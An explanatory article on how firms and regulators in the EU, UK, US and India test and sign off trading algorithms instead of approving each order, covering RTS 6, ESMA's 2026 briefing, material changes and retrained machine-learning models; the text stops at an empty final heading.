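# Testing and approving trading algorithms before release, in place of approving each trade

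## How human review moved from orders to algorithms

In algorithmic trading, computer programs called trading algorithms decide at least one feature of each order for shares, futures or other financial instruments, such as whether to send it, when, at what price or in what size. Firms use algorithms to carry out a strategy, which is decision logic that pursues a trading aim such as market making (offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the gap between the two prices) or arbitrage (profiting from a price difference between markets). Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, wrote for national supervisors.

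Trading algorithms send far more orders than anyone could read, so firms and regulators have moved human review from individual orders to the algorithms themselves. People test and review an algorithm, and a named person or body then makes a recorded decision, called the sign-off, on whether it may trade.

Four rule books recur in this field. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading and sets the basic duties of firms that use it. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), adds detailed rules on testing, approval and controls, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to run automatic risk checks on orders before they reach an exchange. US bank regulators also publish guidance on model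 risk, best known in its 2011 form, under which banks should have people who did not build a model examine it critically.

### Approving each order

Before trading desks were automated, a fund manager who decided to buy a share told a trader, who telephoned a dealer or a broker on the exchange floor, asked for a price, and either agreed to it or hung up. The trader chose how much to buy immediately and how much to leave for the afternoon. This is per-order approval, in which a person accepts or refuses each order before it reaches the market. The approver could see the share, the size, the price and the state of the market at that moment, and could stop the order if the price looked wrong or the size had an extra zero.

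Competition over speed among trading firms ended human approval of most individual orders, but ESMA notes that at some firms a trader must still authorise single orders or batches before they go out. Such firms might argue that they do not trade algorithmically, since the legal definition refers to "limited or no human intervention". That definition is reproduced in the *algorithmic trading* glossary entry of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. ESMA rejects the argument. If a computer set an order's price, size or timing, a trader's later approval does not change that. RTS 6 exempts one kind of algorithm from testing, the kind that only picks investments and leaves people to execute the orders by hand. The exemption does not cover algorithms that compose orders for a trader to approve.

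### The path of one order

Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, followed 2.3 million orders that 961 investment institutions gave to one large US broker between 2012 and 2016. Their data make it possible to trace an order of average size, $287,000 worth of a single company's shares. (The average hides a wide spread. The median order was only $17,000.)

A portfolio manager enters the order in the institution's order management system. Software there checks it against the institution's own rules and the regulator's, and may merge it with a colleague's order for the same share. The order then goes to the trading desk, where a trader picks a broker and one of the broker's algorithms. The trader can also set a start and end time, a price limit, and a maximum percentage of the market's volume. The trader sends all this to the broker as one electronic message. The full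 order is now called a parent order, and normally nobody makes another decision about it, although the trader can watch its progress on a screen and cancel it.

The algorithm then splits the parent order into child orders, partly so that other traders cannot infer from any one of them how much more is to come. It sets each child order's price, size, venue, time limit, and visibility to other traders. Beason and Wahal found that the average parent order ran for 84 minutes and produced 126 child orders, of which 38 led to a trade. The algorithm withdrew most of the others or let them lapse, then tried again at another price or on another venue. The child orders totaled $918,000, more than three times the size of the parent order, because the algorithm kept resubmitting unfilled shares.

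Before an order leaves the firm, it must pass pre-trade controls, which automatically block any order that breaches a set limit. RTS 6 lists the main controls: a band of acceptable prices, a maximum value and size for each order, and a cap on the number of messages. ESMA wants firms to apply the size and value limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to keep a running total of the child orders. Otherwise, a faulty algorithm could keep sending small orders indefinitely, each within the limits.

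An order that passes goes to a trading venue (an exchange or other organised market). The venue's computer looks for an opposite order at a compatible price. If it finds one, it executes the trade, and a report goes back to the broker, then the trading desk, then the portfolio manager's accounts. If not, the order waits or expires.

The person entering an order can also make mistakes. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistyped the order and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, which later fined the firm, its controls blocked $255 billion of this and let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm that would have sold it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Better Regulation,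 a compliance information service, reports that the system had shown pop-up warnings but the trader could override them. This was still per-order approval in a sense, since a person had entered the order and could have stopped it at the warnings. The episode is therefore a reason not to treat per-order approval as the standard against which to judge later methods.

### Why a person cannot approve each order

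To return to approving each order, a firm would need as many approvers as its orders per second multiplied by the seconds each decision takes, assuming orders arrive at a steady rate.

Lime Trading's *2026 Is Off to a Strong Start* (2026) supplies a rate for one US broker. In the first 25 trading days of that year its platform handled 3.8 billion new orders, replacements and cancellations, or 152 million a day. The regular US trading session lasts six and a half hours, which is 23,400 seconds, so if all the messages fell within it they came at about 6,500 a second. Allow five seconds for a decision, which is not long to read an order and think about it:

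6,500 messages per second × 5 seconds ≈ 32,500 people

The broker would need more than 3,000 approvers, all working without a break from the opening bell to the close, even if only one message in ten called for a decision. Not every message would, since cancelling an order hardly needs approval and some replacements are trivial. On its busiest day to that point, the broker accounted for only a little over 1 percent of US share volume.

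Lynn Martin, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told an interviewer that the exchange received 1.2 trillion messages on a peak day in April 2025, compared with about 350 billion on a volatile day four years earlier (Roytburg, 2025, *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*). Reviewing each message for five seconds would have occupied about 256 million people for the whole trading day. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that the exchange had passed a trillion messages in a day for only the third time.

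A patient clerk could keep up with the child orders from a single parent order, which in Beason and Wahal's data number 126 in 84 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. But the clerk would face two other difficulties, and hiring more clerks would solve neither.

Having a clerk approve each child order would delay trading. Child orders that were priced to trade at once, and did trade, typically took 0.12 seconds. A five-second pause for approval is about forty times as long, and the market price would often have moved by the time the clerk approved the order. A single child order also gives the clerk very little to judge. It is worth about $7,300 on average, and it looks much the same whether the parent order behind it is sensible or a typing error. To tell the difference, the clerk would need to see the parent order and the other 125 child orders, which would amount to reviewing what the algorithm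 does.

### The life of a release

A release is a version of code and settings that a firm puts into live trading. Firms differ in how they take a release from idea to market, especially in the early steps, which regulators describe least. FIA (2019), the futures industry's trade body, covers software development, change management and testing separately in its guide to automated trading systems. The best recent evidence on the later steps is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade algorithmically with their own money.

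An algorithm starts with an idea, such as a researcher noticing that the prices of two related contracts tend to drift apart and come back together. The head of the desk decides whether the idea is worth a developer's time, based on little more than a written argument and some charts of past prices. If the idea goes ahead, many of the firms in the FCA's review record the resulting algorithm in an inventory, with a description of its intended behaviour, its owner, the markets it may trade on and the people who may operate it.

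A developer then writes the code and decides many things the proposal left open, such as what should happen when a price feed stops sending data. Some of these choices go into the configuration, which is the set of flags, parameters and limits outside the code that change what it does. In code review, a second developer reads the changed lines and either accepts them or sends them back. This reviewer sees the program as text and has to imagine how it will behave in a market.

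The next decisions are based on test results. A backtest runs the strategy on past market data, and the researcher decides whether to continue based on the profits and losses it would have made. A simulation runs the algorithm in an artificial or replayed market, away from the live systems, so that developers and risk staff can watch how it behaves under stress. Some of the ten firms invented stressful scenarios, others replayed historical ones, and others did both. Approvers at firms that used another company's algorithm relied on that company's simulations.

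A conformance test checks only whether the algorithm exchanges messages correctly with the trading venue's system. It does not measure profitability, so an algorithm that loses money on every trade can pass. The FCA found that procedures differ a good deal between venues, and some firms run many more tests than the venue requires. The firm's technical staff see which messages succeeded and which failed, and have the failures fixed.

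RTS 6 then requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the algorithm before it trades. At many of the ten firms, several departments also had to approve it, and at some a senior manager approved every change, however small. Compliance staff at some firms pressed developers hard on how the algorithm would behave in the market, but at others they knew too little about the technology to do so.

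Approvers essentially see a file containing a description of the algorithm, the test results and the proposed limits. The file has had no common format. Jim Kaye is executive director of FIX, the body responsible for the industry's standard messaging language. In The TRADE's *Strengthening testing and approval workflows amid algo trading recommendations from industry body*, he complains that firms are inconsistent in how they meet and communicate the testing requirement. FIX has now recommended a standard way to define a configuration, run the tests, report the results and approve the algorithm.

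Live trading starts small. Firms in the FCA's review sent pilot trades into the real market and scrutinised them closely, then slowly expanded the algorithm's activity in phases. At this stage there are few enough orders for people to look at them individually again. The trader in charge and the risk staff compare what the algorithm does with what they expected from the simulation, and decide whether to raise its limits.

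Once the algorithm is trading at full scale, the trader and an independent risk function watch positions, totals and automatic alerts. They can tighten a limit, pause the algorithm, or cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but they no longer pick out individual bad orders from among thousands.

Algorithms also change after release, as developers fix faults, traders adjust parameters, and the firm takes them to new markets. Each time, someone has to decide whether the change is material, meaning large enough to require new testing and a new sign-off. If a new release causes problems, the firm may return the live system to an earlier version, a step called a rollback. Many of the ten firms put even a long-established algorithm through the full review when they took it to a new market, because its record elsewhere might not carry over.

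When traders approved each order, they could read what they were approving. A person who signs off an algorithm approves orders that do not yet exist and will probably never look at most of them, so it is less clear what that person controls.

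## What the law requires before and after an algorithm trades

Article 5 of RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys it, and again before any substantial update. This authorisation comes from inside the firm, unlike the authorisation a regulator gives a firm to do business. MiFID II requires firms to tell their regulator that they trade algorithmically, and the regulator can then demand descriptions of their strategies, limits and tests. The regulator does not have to approve an algorithm before it trades.

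A firm must also record when each material change to its trading software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. An investigator can use this record to trace a faulty release to the person who approved it. The firm remains legally responsible, however. The European Commission placed the duties in RTS 6 on the firm, which keeps them even when it buys its software from somebody else.

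Article 5 sets no conditions on who the authorising person may be. The person need not be senior, work outside the trading desk, or have read the code. Other articles narrow the choice a little. Article 1 separates the tasks of trading desks from those of risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading, and Article 3 requires enough staff with technical knowledge. But the wording of Article 5 would still allow a firm to designate the head of the desk that stands to profit from the algorithm.

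### What the tests must ensure

Before authorisation come the tests. A firm must have clear methods for developing and testing its algorithms, and Article 5 lists four things that these methods must ensure:

- The algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner.
- It complies with the firm's obligations under RTS 6.
- It complies with the rules and systems of the trading venues it uses.
- It does not contribute to disorderly trading, it keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and the firm can switch it off there if necessary.

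"Ensure" sets a demanding standard, since no test covers every market an algorithm will meet. Checking the first item, unintended behaviour, also depends on a record of what the firm intended, because a tester who has only the code can find out what the algorithm does but not whether the firm intended it. None of the four items concerns profit, so a firm may lawfully authorise an algorithm that it expects to lose money, provided the losses do not disturb the market or breach another rule.

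Article 7 requires firms to test three of the four items in an environment separate from live trading. It defines the live environment to include market data, databases and risk control systems as well as the software that sends orders, so a test that shares a database with live trading would fail the requirement. Article 7 omits the fourth item, compliance with the venue's rules and systems, which firms check partly through conformance tests with the venue. A firm may use a test environment provided by a venue or software vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

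This responsibility is hard to meet for an algorithm the firm did not write. The FCA found firms using other companies' algorithms without a good technical understanding of how those companies had developed them. ESMA expects contracts to give the firm access to test documents and the power to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

The exemption for algorithms that only pick investments comes from Article 5(6), which limits authorisation, the four items and retesting to algorithms "leading to order execution". The Commission's recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, link the testing requirements to the harm an algorithm could do to an orderly market. If a model picks forty shares to sell and traders telephone a broker to sell each one, nobody has to authorise the model under Article 5, even if it is wrong about all forty. The firm must still have development and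 testing methods and keep a record of material changes, because Article 5(6) does not remove those two duties.

### Orders that a trader approves

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA took the view that a trader's approval does not exempt a firm from these rules. The briefing resulted from a joint exercise with national regulators in 2024, which followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. The exercise covered pre-trade controls, but ESMA also used the briefing to settle definitions because national supervisors had been applying them differently.

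As ESMA reads MiFID II, trading counts as algorithmic unless people determine every parameter of the order. If a program proposes buying 10,000 shares at €20.05 and a trader clicks to accept, the program has chosen the size and price, so somebody should have authorised it before the trader saw its first proposal. If the program only alerts the trader that the share looks cheap, and the trader then sets the size and price and executes the order without an algorithm, the rules on algorithmic trading do not apply.

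A firm might object that this undervalues the trader's approval, since someone who must click before each order can stop a runaway program, which is a large part of what the rules are for. But the wording of the definition partly supports ESMA. The phrase "limited or no human intervention" describes how the computer determines the parameters, and a trader who accepts a finished order has not helped to determine them. The Citigroup case also suggests that a click may be a weak safeguard, since the trader there could override the warnings. And RTS 6 adjusts its governance duties to the nature, scale and complexity of the business, so a firm that sends thirty orders a day through a careful trader does not need governance as elaborate as a high-speed market maker's.

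The briefing is not binding, and a court could read the definition differently. The law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, still advises clients to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect, and suggests that UK firms may find it useful too. CMS questions the briefing's breadth. ESMA infers that most firms licensed to deal on their own account probably trade algorithmically, but CMS points out that many investment managers have no direct connection to a trading venue. CMS also finds it unclear how ESMA's approach would work when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. ESMA makes the executing firm responsible for compliance, although that firm may know little about how the order was generated.

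### Compliance staff and the yearly report

Article 2 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. They must be in continuous contact with people who know the code in detail, but need not be able to read it. They must also be able to reach whoever can cancel all the firm's orders at once, or have that power themselves. Article 3 adds that risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for algorithmic trading. This authority applies to trading that causes disorder or raises suspicions of market abuse, so neither article gives compliance a veto over a release. Some firms create one in their own procedures.

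Article 9 requires every firm to assess itself once a year and issue a validation report. The assessment covers the firm's algorithms, strategies and systems, its process for approving them, its business continuity plans, and its compliance with MiFID II's article on algorithmic trading. It also includes a stress test of the systems' capacity.

The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff and tells compliance about any deficiencies. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies the report identifies. At a small firm without internal auditors, the report may go from its author to senior management without anyone checking it. Senior management also chose the person who authorises the algorithms, so it is approving a report on arrangements it set up.

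ESMA wants the assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article, stating whether the firm complies with each one and why. It also wants supervisors to look at how the assessment deals with artificial intelligence, which RTS 6 does not mention. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how they work. This goes further than RTS 6, because a person can know in general how a machine-learning model works without being able to explain a particular order. CMS remarks that many AI tools may not be explainable. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before high-risk systems go on the market, but trading algorithms are not currently on the high-risk list, which comes up for review every year.

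### What the FCA found at ten firms

For its 2025 review, the FCA selected large, medium and small firms and first read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It checked whether they addressed every part of RTS 6, how good they were, and whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusions. It then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

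Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, and most firms understood the requirements better. The largest firms generally wrote the most thorough ones. Some firms brought in external auditors, who often recommended improvements that the firm then had to track and complete. The FCA found that other firms had out-of-date policies and unclear processes, and were slow to fix deficiencies. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff.

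The omission of training matters because compliance skills varied widely between the firms and were one of the weaker areas. Some compliance teams took little part in the main processes, and some staff did not properly understand the pre-trade and post-trade controls. At some firms the risk function did more of the oversight, which RTS 6 allows, but Article 2 still applies to compliance staff.

Algorithm inventories were better. Most were complete, although some did not list the people approved to operate each algorithm. Global teams developed many of the algorithms, which the UK firms then put through local controls and approval. Most firms had also documented how they deploy algorithms and who is accountable at each stage, but some boards received no management information about deployments. Without it, a board would find it hard to know whether the person it relies on for authorisations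 was refusing any.

The FCA reports these findings as applying to "some", "many" or "most" firms, so a reader cannot tell whether a weakness affected two firms or four. FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the one public number: the regulator used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a formal statement by someone senior that the firm has taken, or will take, a particular action. The review covered no banks or brokers that run algorithms for clients. It started from documents that the firms had written about themselves, so it is good evidence of how firms document their controls but weaker evidence of how well the algorithms behaved.

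### Recent changes in the EU and the UK

The main duties have changed little. ESMA (2026) says its briefing complements the existing requirements, and may update it as markets and technology develop. In the UK, the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* contains a version of Article 9 dated 23 October 2025. The new wording replaces references to EU law with references to UK law, but keeps the same people responsible for writing, auditing and approving the yearly report.

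The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lists RTS 6 among the inherited EU laws that the UK will revoke, but the government had not brought that revocation into force by July 2024. The FCA has since proposed moving the provisions of RTS 7, which covers trading venues, into its Handbook and revoking RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. If RTS 6 is also moved or revoked, the UK and EU duties could begin to diverge.

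### Approvers in the United States

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with market access to review its risk controls regularly. Each year the chief executive must certify that the controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place. The law leaves the approval of individual algorithms to the firm, which may release hundreds of versions of its software between certifications without the chief executive knowing about any of them.

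Having the chief executive certify the controls has some merit, because they apply to every order, whichever algorithm sent it, and the chief executive can pay for better ones. But a certificate is reliable only if the inquiry behind it was thorough, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later found Knight Capital's certificate defective.

In Regulatory Notice 15-09, issued in 2015, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommends practices for assessing the risk of trading algorithms, developing and testing software, and supervising live systems. For example, it suggests that a firm keep a short description of each strategy so that compliance staff can understand what the strategy is meant to do without starting from the code. The recommendations let each firm decide who approves a release.

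Since January 2017, FINRA has also required people to register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. They must pass the securities trader examination, which covers markets and trading rules but not programming. Registration ensures that developers have studied the rules an algorithm could break, but it gives no assurance about the algorithm itself, which could still contain coding mistakes.

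The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, considered going further. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would still have let firms approve their own algorithms, but it would have set standards for developing and testing them, required some firms trading for themselves to register, and given officials access to source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to this access because their code is often their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. It instead adopted broad principles that require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading.

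### Exchange approval in India

In India, a broker needs an exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers to ordinary investors, and the exchange's approval for any change to one. These requirements come from *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from SEBI, the country's markets regulator. The exchange assigns a unique identifier to the algorithm's orders, runs simulation tests, monitors the algorithm's behaviour, and can shut off all orders carrying that identifier.

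SEBI distinguishes algorithms by whether the user can see their logic. The logic of a white-box algorithm is open, and the user could reproduce it. The provider of a black-box algorithm, whose logic the user cannot see, must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it must register the result as a new algorithm. The circular requires the provider to confirm to the exchange that the report exists, but not to hand it over, so the exchange may be relying on the provider's word for the research behind the algorithms that are hardest for customers to judge.

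*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), adds that providers' algorithms must run on the broker's own servers, so that the broker keeps control of risk. After an algorithm is registered, NSE requires the auditors who inspect brokers' systems to report it if it fails any of 38 checks.

Investors who write their own algorithms face lighter rules. According to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, they need to register an algorithm only if it sends more than 10 orders a second to an exchange. The broker must reject orders above that rate from an unregistered algorithm. The regular session on the National Stock Exchange lasts six and a quarter hours, or 22,500 seconds, so an algorithm that stayed at the limit all day could send 225,000 orders without the exchange having approved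 the algorithm.

The lighter regime gives brokers a reason to describe customers as programmers. In November 2026 Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that the exchange had warned brokers and algorithm providers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients. A broker must obtain an undertaking from each such client, in which the client confirms that they qualify and gives up the right to use the exchange's grievance process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker may be penalised 5,000 rupees for each missing undertaking, up to a maximum of 100,000 rupees, which it reaches at 20 clients.

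It is too early to judge the results, because the rules have applied to all brokers only since 1 April 2026. SEBI first planned to start in August 2025, then moved the date to October. In a further circular, SEBI (2025) gave brokers who were not ready a series of deadlines, because most had said they needed more time to change their systems.

### Self-assessment and outside approval compared

The best argument for leaving approval with the firm is that the firm knows its algorithms and can act quickly. *NSE Mandates Retail Algo Strategy Registration in New August 2025 Guidelines*, from the Indian broker Angel One, gives 10 working days as the time needed to register a standard algorithm. If each change of logic took as long to approve, and the developer waited for one approval before seeking the next, the algorithm could change about 25 times a year. That may be enough for a product sold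 to the public, but not for a market maker that adjusts its software every week or needs to fix a fault before the market opens the next day. SEBI allows exchanges a faster route for some kinds of algorithm, which suggests it saw this problem.

Outside approval also requires a firm to show its logic to somebody else. SEBI told exchanges to work out protections such as non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. The fate of Regulation AT shows how hard trading firms will fight to keep their code private. Even an exchange that sees the logic may understand it less well than its developers do.

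One argument against self-assessment is that firms have an incentive to release algorithms hastily, because they keep the profits while other traders bear part of the losses if a release disrupts the market. Under RTS 6, the people who authorise the algorithm, write the yearly report, audit it and approve it can all work for the same firm. The FCA's findings illustrate the problem, since a firm that neglects compliance training may also omit it from its self-assessment. An outside reviewer comparing the self-assessment with RTS 6 would quickly notice the missing article.

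An exchange is also an imperfect outside reviewer. It earns fees from trading, so it has some reason to approve algorithms that trade a lot. It can observe how an algorithm's orders behave on its own market, but it sees less of what the same firm does elsewhere.

Whether an outsider should approve an algorithm depends largely on whom the approval is meant to protect. Thousands of retail customers may run the same purchased algorithm without being able to judge it, and a slow outside check seems worth the delay in that case. For professional firms that change their software constantly, the burden of getting outside approval for every change would probably outweigh the benefit of the errors it caught. A less burdensome option would be for an outsider to examine these firms' approval process once a year. Some of the ten firms in the FCA's review already pay external auditors to do this, but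 RTS 6 does not require it.

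## What counts as a material change

A person who signs off an algorithm approves a particular version of its code, with particular settings, for particular markets. If a developer later changes any of these, the algorithm in use is not exactly the one that was tested. Firms cannot repeat all the testing and approval for every change, so they repeat it only for material ones, and the changes a sign-off covers depend on how the firm defines "material". A firm that counts almost nothing as material can largely rewrite its software over several years and still trade under the original approval.

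### Undefined terms in RTS 6

RTS 6 uses several terms for an important change but defines none of them. In the UK text of its testing chapter, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, Article 5 requires authorisation for a "substantial update" and further testing after "substantial changes" to the trading system or to the firm's access to a venue. It also requires the firm to record any "material change" to its software. Article 6 requires a new conformance test before a "material update".

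A lawyer could argue that "material" and "substantial" mean different things. Suppose a developer makes an algorithm wait two seconds instead of one before it resubmits an unfilled order. The firm might record the change as material but decide that it is not substantial, and so never show it to the person whom senior management designated to authorise algorithms. The record must name whoever approved the change, but that could be another developer. The firm might also argue that a number in a settings file is not software, in which case it would not need to record the change at all.

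ESMA's 2026 briefing closes most of these gaps. It defines both a material change and a substantial update as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. That covers settings as well as code. ESMA also lists six types of change after which firms should consider retesting.

| Type of change | ESMA's examples |
|---|---|
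| Logic or decision rules | Altering how the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity |
| Execution behaviour | Modifying order types, the way the algorithm splits orders, or their routing |
| Scope | Using the algorithm for new instruments, venues or asset classes |
| Risk controls | Changing thresholds, alert triggers or the logic of the kill switch, which cancels all outstanding orders |
| External dependencies | Replacing a supplier or data feed, or changing trading systems or market access |
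| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components |

In the briefing, ESMA says that firms must test after every material change, but it describes retesting after the listed changes only as something that good practice would lead a firm to consider. A firm could therefore read the table as a list of candidates, any of which it may still judge immaterial. That is probably the better reading, since otherwise a firm would have to retest an algorithm each time somebody adjusted an alert. But the definition of a material change is very broad, since almost any change to a program "may" alter its behaviour. The exceptions, such as correcting the spelling in a developer's comment, are seldom disputed.

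A firm also has to define what is being changed, which may be a single algorithm or a whole strategy. *Algorithmic trading – governance and controls* (2021), from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found that some firms regarded each algorithm as a complete strategy, while others used one algorithm as a component of several strategies. If five strategies share a component, a single edit to it changes all five, and testing the component alone will not show how each strategy responds. ESMA warns that, without a shared definition of a strategy, firms may count too many, claiming to have thousands, or too few, treating many instruments and venues as one. A firm that counts too few can miss changes. If it has approved "market making in European shares" as a single strategy, adding another country's exchange will not look like a change.

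### Hard cases

Suppose an execution algorithm is limited by default to 10 percent of the trading in a share. If a trader raises the limit to 15 percent for one parent order, that would not count as a change to the algorithm, because its developers built it to take that number from the trader. Raising the default to 15 percent also leaves the code unchanged, but every later order that relies on the default will trade more aggressively.

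A firm can test an algorithm across a range of values for a parameter, say 5 to 20 percent, and approve the whole range. A change to that parameter is then material only if it goes outside the range. This works well for one parameter but less well for many, because parameters interact. An algorithm with ten parameters has 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values alone, and testing each parameter separately covers very few of them.

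ESMA is stricter about the limits in pre-trade controls. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Any revision of a hard block's parameters, however small, should involve the risk management and compliance functions. Otherwise a trader whose order hit the limit could raise it.

Using an existing algorithm in a new market requires no change to the code, but ESMA lists it under scope, and Article 5 requires firms to adapt their tests to the markets where they will use the algorithm. The same code can behave differently in a new market. An algorithm that reprices its orders whenever the price moves by a cent will send fifty times as many messages in a share whose price moves a hundred times a minute as in one whose price moves twice a minute.

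Upgrades to a software library are harder to classify. A library is ready-made code, often from outside the firm, that a developer's program relies on. A developer might install a new version to fix a security flaw, without intending to change how the algorithm trades. But if the new version rounds half a cent up where the old one rounded down, some orders will go out at different prices. Libraries do not appear in ESMA's table, and ESMA's definition is circular here, because the firm may have to test the upgrade to find out whether it needs testing. An easy solution is to run the algorithm with the old and new versions on the same recorded market data and compare every order. Any difference makes the change material. If there is none, the firm has decent evidence that the upgrade is harmless, at least in conditions like those recorded.

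A replaced data feed is easier to classify, since ESMA names it. If the new feed records a missing price as zero where the old one left a blank, an algorithm may calculate that a share has lost all its value and start selling. Suppliers and venues also change their own systems. Article 6 covers part of this problem by requiring a new conformance test when a venue makes a material change to its systems, even if the trading firm has changed nothing.

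### Retrained models and changed markets

Machine learning makes changes of this kind routine. Retraining a model on newer data replaces its weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts, and can leave the surrounding code unchanged.

The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes a 2022 investigation in which the regulator surveyed and interviewed Dutch firms that trade at high frequency with their own money. Between 80 and 100 percent of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. This component typically predicted a price from hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the firms updated its weights regularly. The AFM asked when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, but did not answer the question. It noted that the answer affects supervision as well as testing, because firms' transaction reports identify the algorithm behind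 each trade. If a retrained algorithm keeps its old name, a supervisor looking for suspicious behaviour may treat two different trading patterns as one.

When discussing explainability, firms in the investigation said that people should judge any algorithm by its orders and trades, however it arrived at them. That is an argument for treating retraining lightly. Their models also had little freedom to act, because the model predicted a price and fixed rules then determined whether to send, amend or cancel an order. Retraining could change when the algorithm bought, but not give it a new kind of action.

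This argument has some force, but it does not show that retraining is immaterial, because an algorithm that can only buy, sell, amend and cancel can still buy far too much. The AFM also thought it might be difficult or even impossible to know before deployment how a machine-learning algorithm would trade. ESMA has since settled the question by putting retraining on its list, but a firm that retrains a model every night would face about 250 retests a year for that model.

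The obvious compromise is to approve the retraining procedure. The approver would set the inputs, the period of data, and how far a new model's predictions may differ from those of the last version that people tested. A retrained model within these bounds could go live after automatic checks. A model outside them, or a change to the procedure, would need a new sign-off. This seems workable for models that predict prices. The drawback is that the approver moves another step away from the market, since they approve a procedure for producing models whose predictions will lead to orders. The approach would work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which action to take, because bounds on predictions do not limit its choice of actions. The AFM found no firm in its sample using that technique in 2022, but most of the firms thought it might become promising.

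Market conditions can also change when the firm has not changed its algorithm, as in August 2007, when many strategies that had tested well lost money at the same time. ESMA's definition does not cover this case, because it requires a modification. Suppose a firm tested a market-making algorithm when the gap between buying and selling prices was usually one cent, and the gap is now ten. The sign-off is still formally valid, and the yearly self-assessment may be eleven months away. Some firms in the FCA's review partly addressed this problem by running simulations frequently, whether or not anything had changed, and quickly adding new episodes of market stress to their test data. A firm could go further and make a sign-off expire on a fixed date, or when volatility moves outside the range in which the firm tested the algorithm.

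### Small changes that add up

Many trading algorithms need regular recalibration, which means adjusting their settings to fit recent data. Each adjustment may be too small to matter. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only when a change moves a setting by 5 percent or more, and a weekly recalibration raises the algorithm's usual order size, at first 1,000 shares, by 2 percent. After fifty weeks the order size is:

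1,000 × 1.02^50 ≈ 2,692 shares

The setting is now about 2.7 times its original value, no single change came near the threshold, and nobody has tested the algorithm since the first week.

Fifty recalibrations would rarely all move the setting in the same direction, though steady growth in trading volume could produce something close to that. If each one is equally likely to raise or lower the setting by 2 percent, the increases and decreases partly cancel out. After fifty steps, the setting would typically be about 14 percent from where it started (2 percent times the square root of fifty), which is still nearly three times the threshold.

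ESMA warns firms about this risk twice, once in general and once for artificial intelligence. Its wording closely follows the earlier *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK. The PRA's draft had included a separate expectation for models that recalibrate themselves. Some respondents objected that recalculating performance tests automatically would take too much computing power and might be impractical for algorithmic trading. The PRA merged that expectation into its general one on model changes, but it still expects firms to manage the risk that small changes add up. KPMG (2023), in a summary for clients, says that firms should assess the sum of the changes over "a sufficiently long period". The length of that period matters because a setting that rises by 2 percent a week would rise by 29 percent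 between quarterly checks.

A better rule is to measure each change from the last tested value instead of last week's value. In the first example, the third recalibration takes the order size to 1,061 shares, which is more than 5 percent above 1,000, so the firm retests and measures later changes from 1,061. Over fifty weeks it would retest 16 times, or only about five times if the recalibrations go up and down at random. The objection about computing power is much weaker under this rule, since comparing two numbers takes almost no computing power and the full tests run only when the gap is large.

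The rule still applies to the size of the change in the setting, while ESMA and the PRA are worried about the model's output, which can change by much more or much less. Consider an algorithm that buys whenever its predicted gain exceeds a cutoff. If most of its predictions fall just short of the cutoff, lowering the cutoff by 2 percent could trigger many more orders, while raising it by 20 percent might change almost nothing. So a firm should also compare what the algorithm does with what the last tested version would have done on the same data.

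### How many changes people can review

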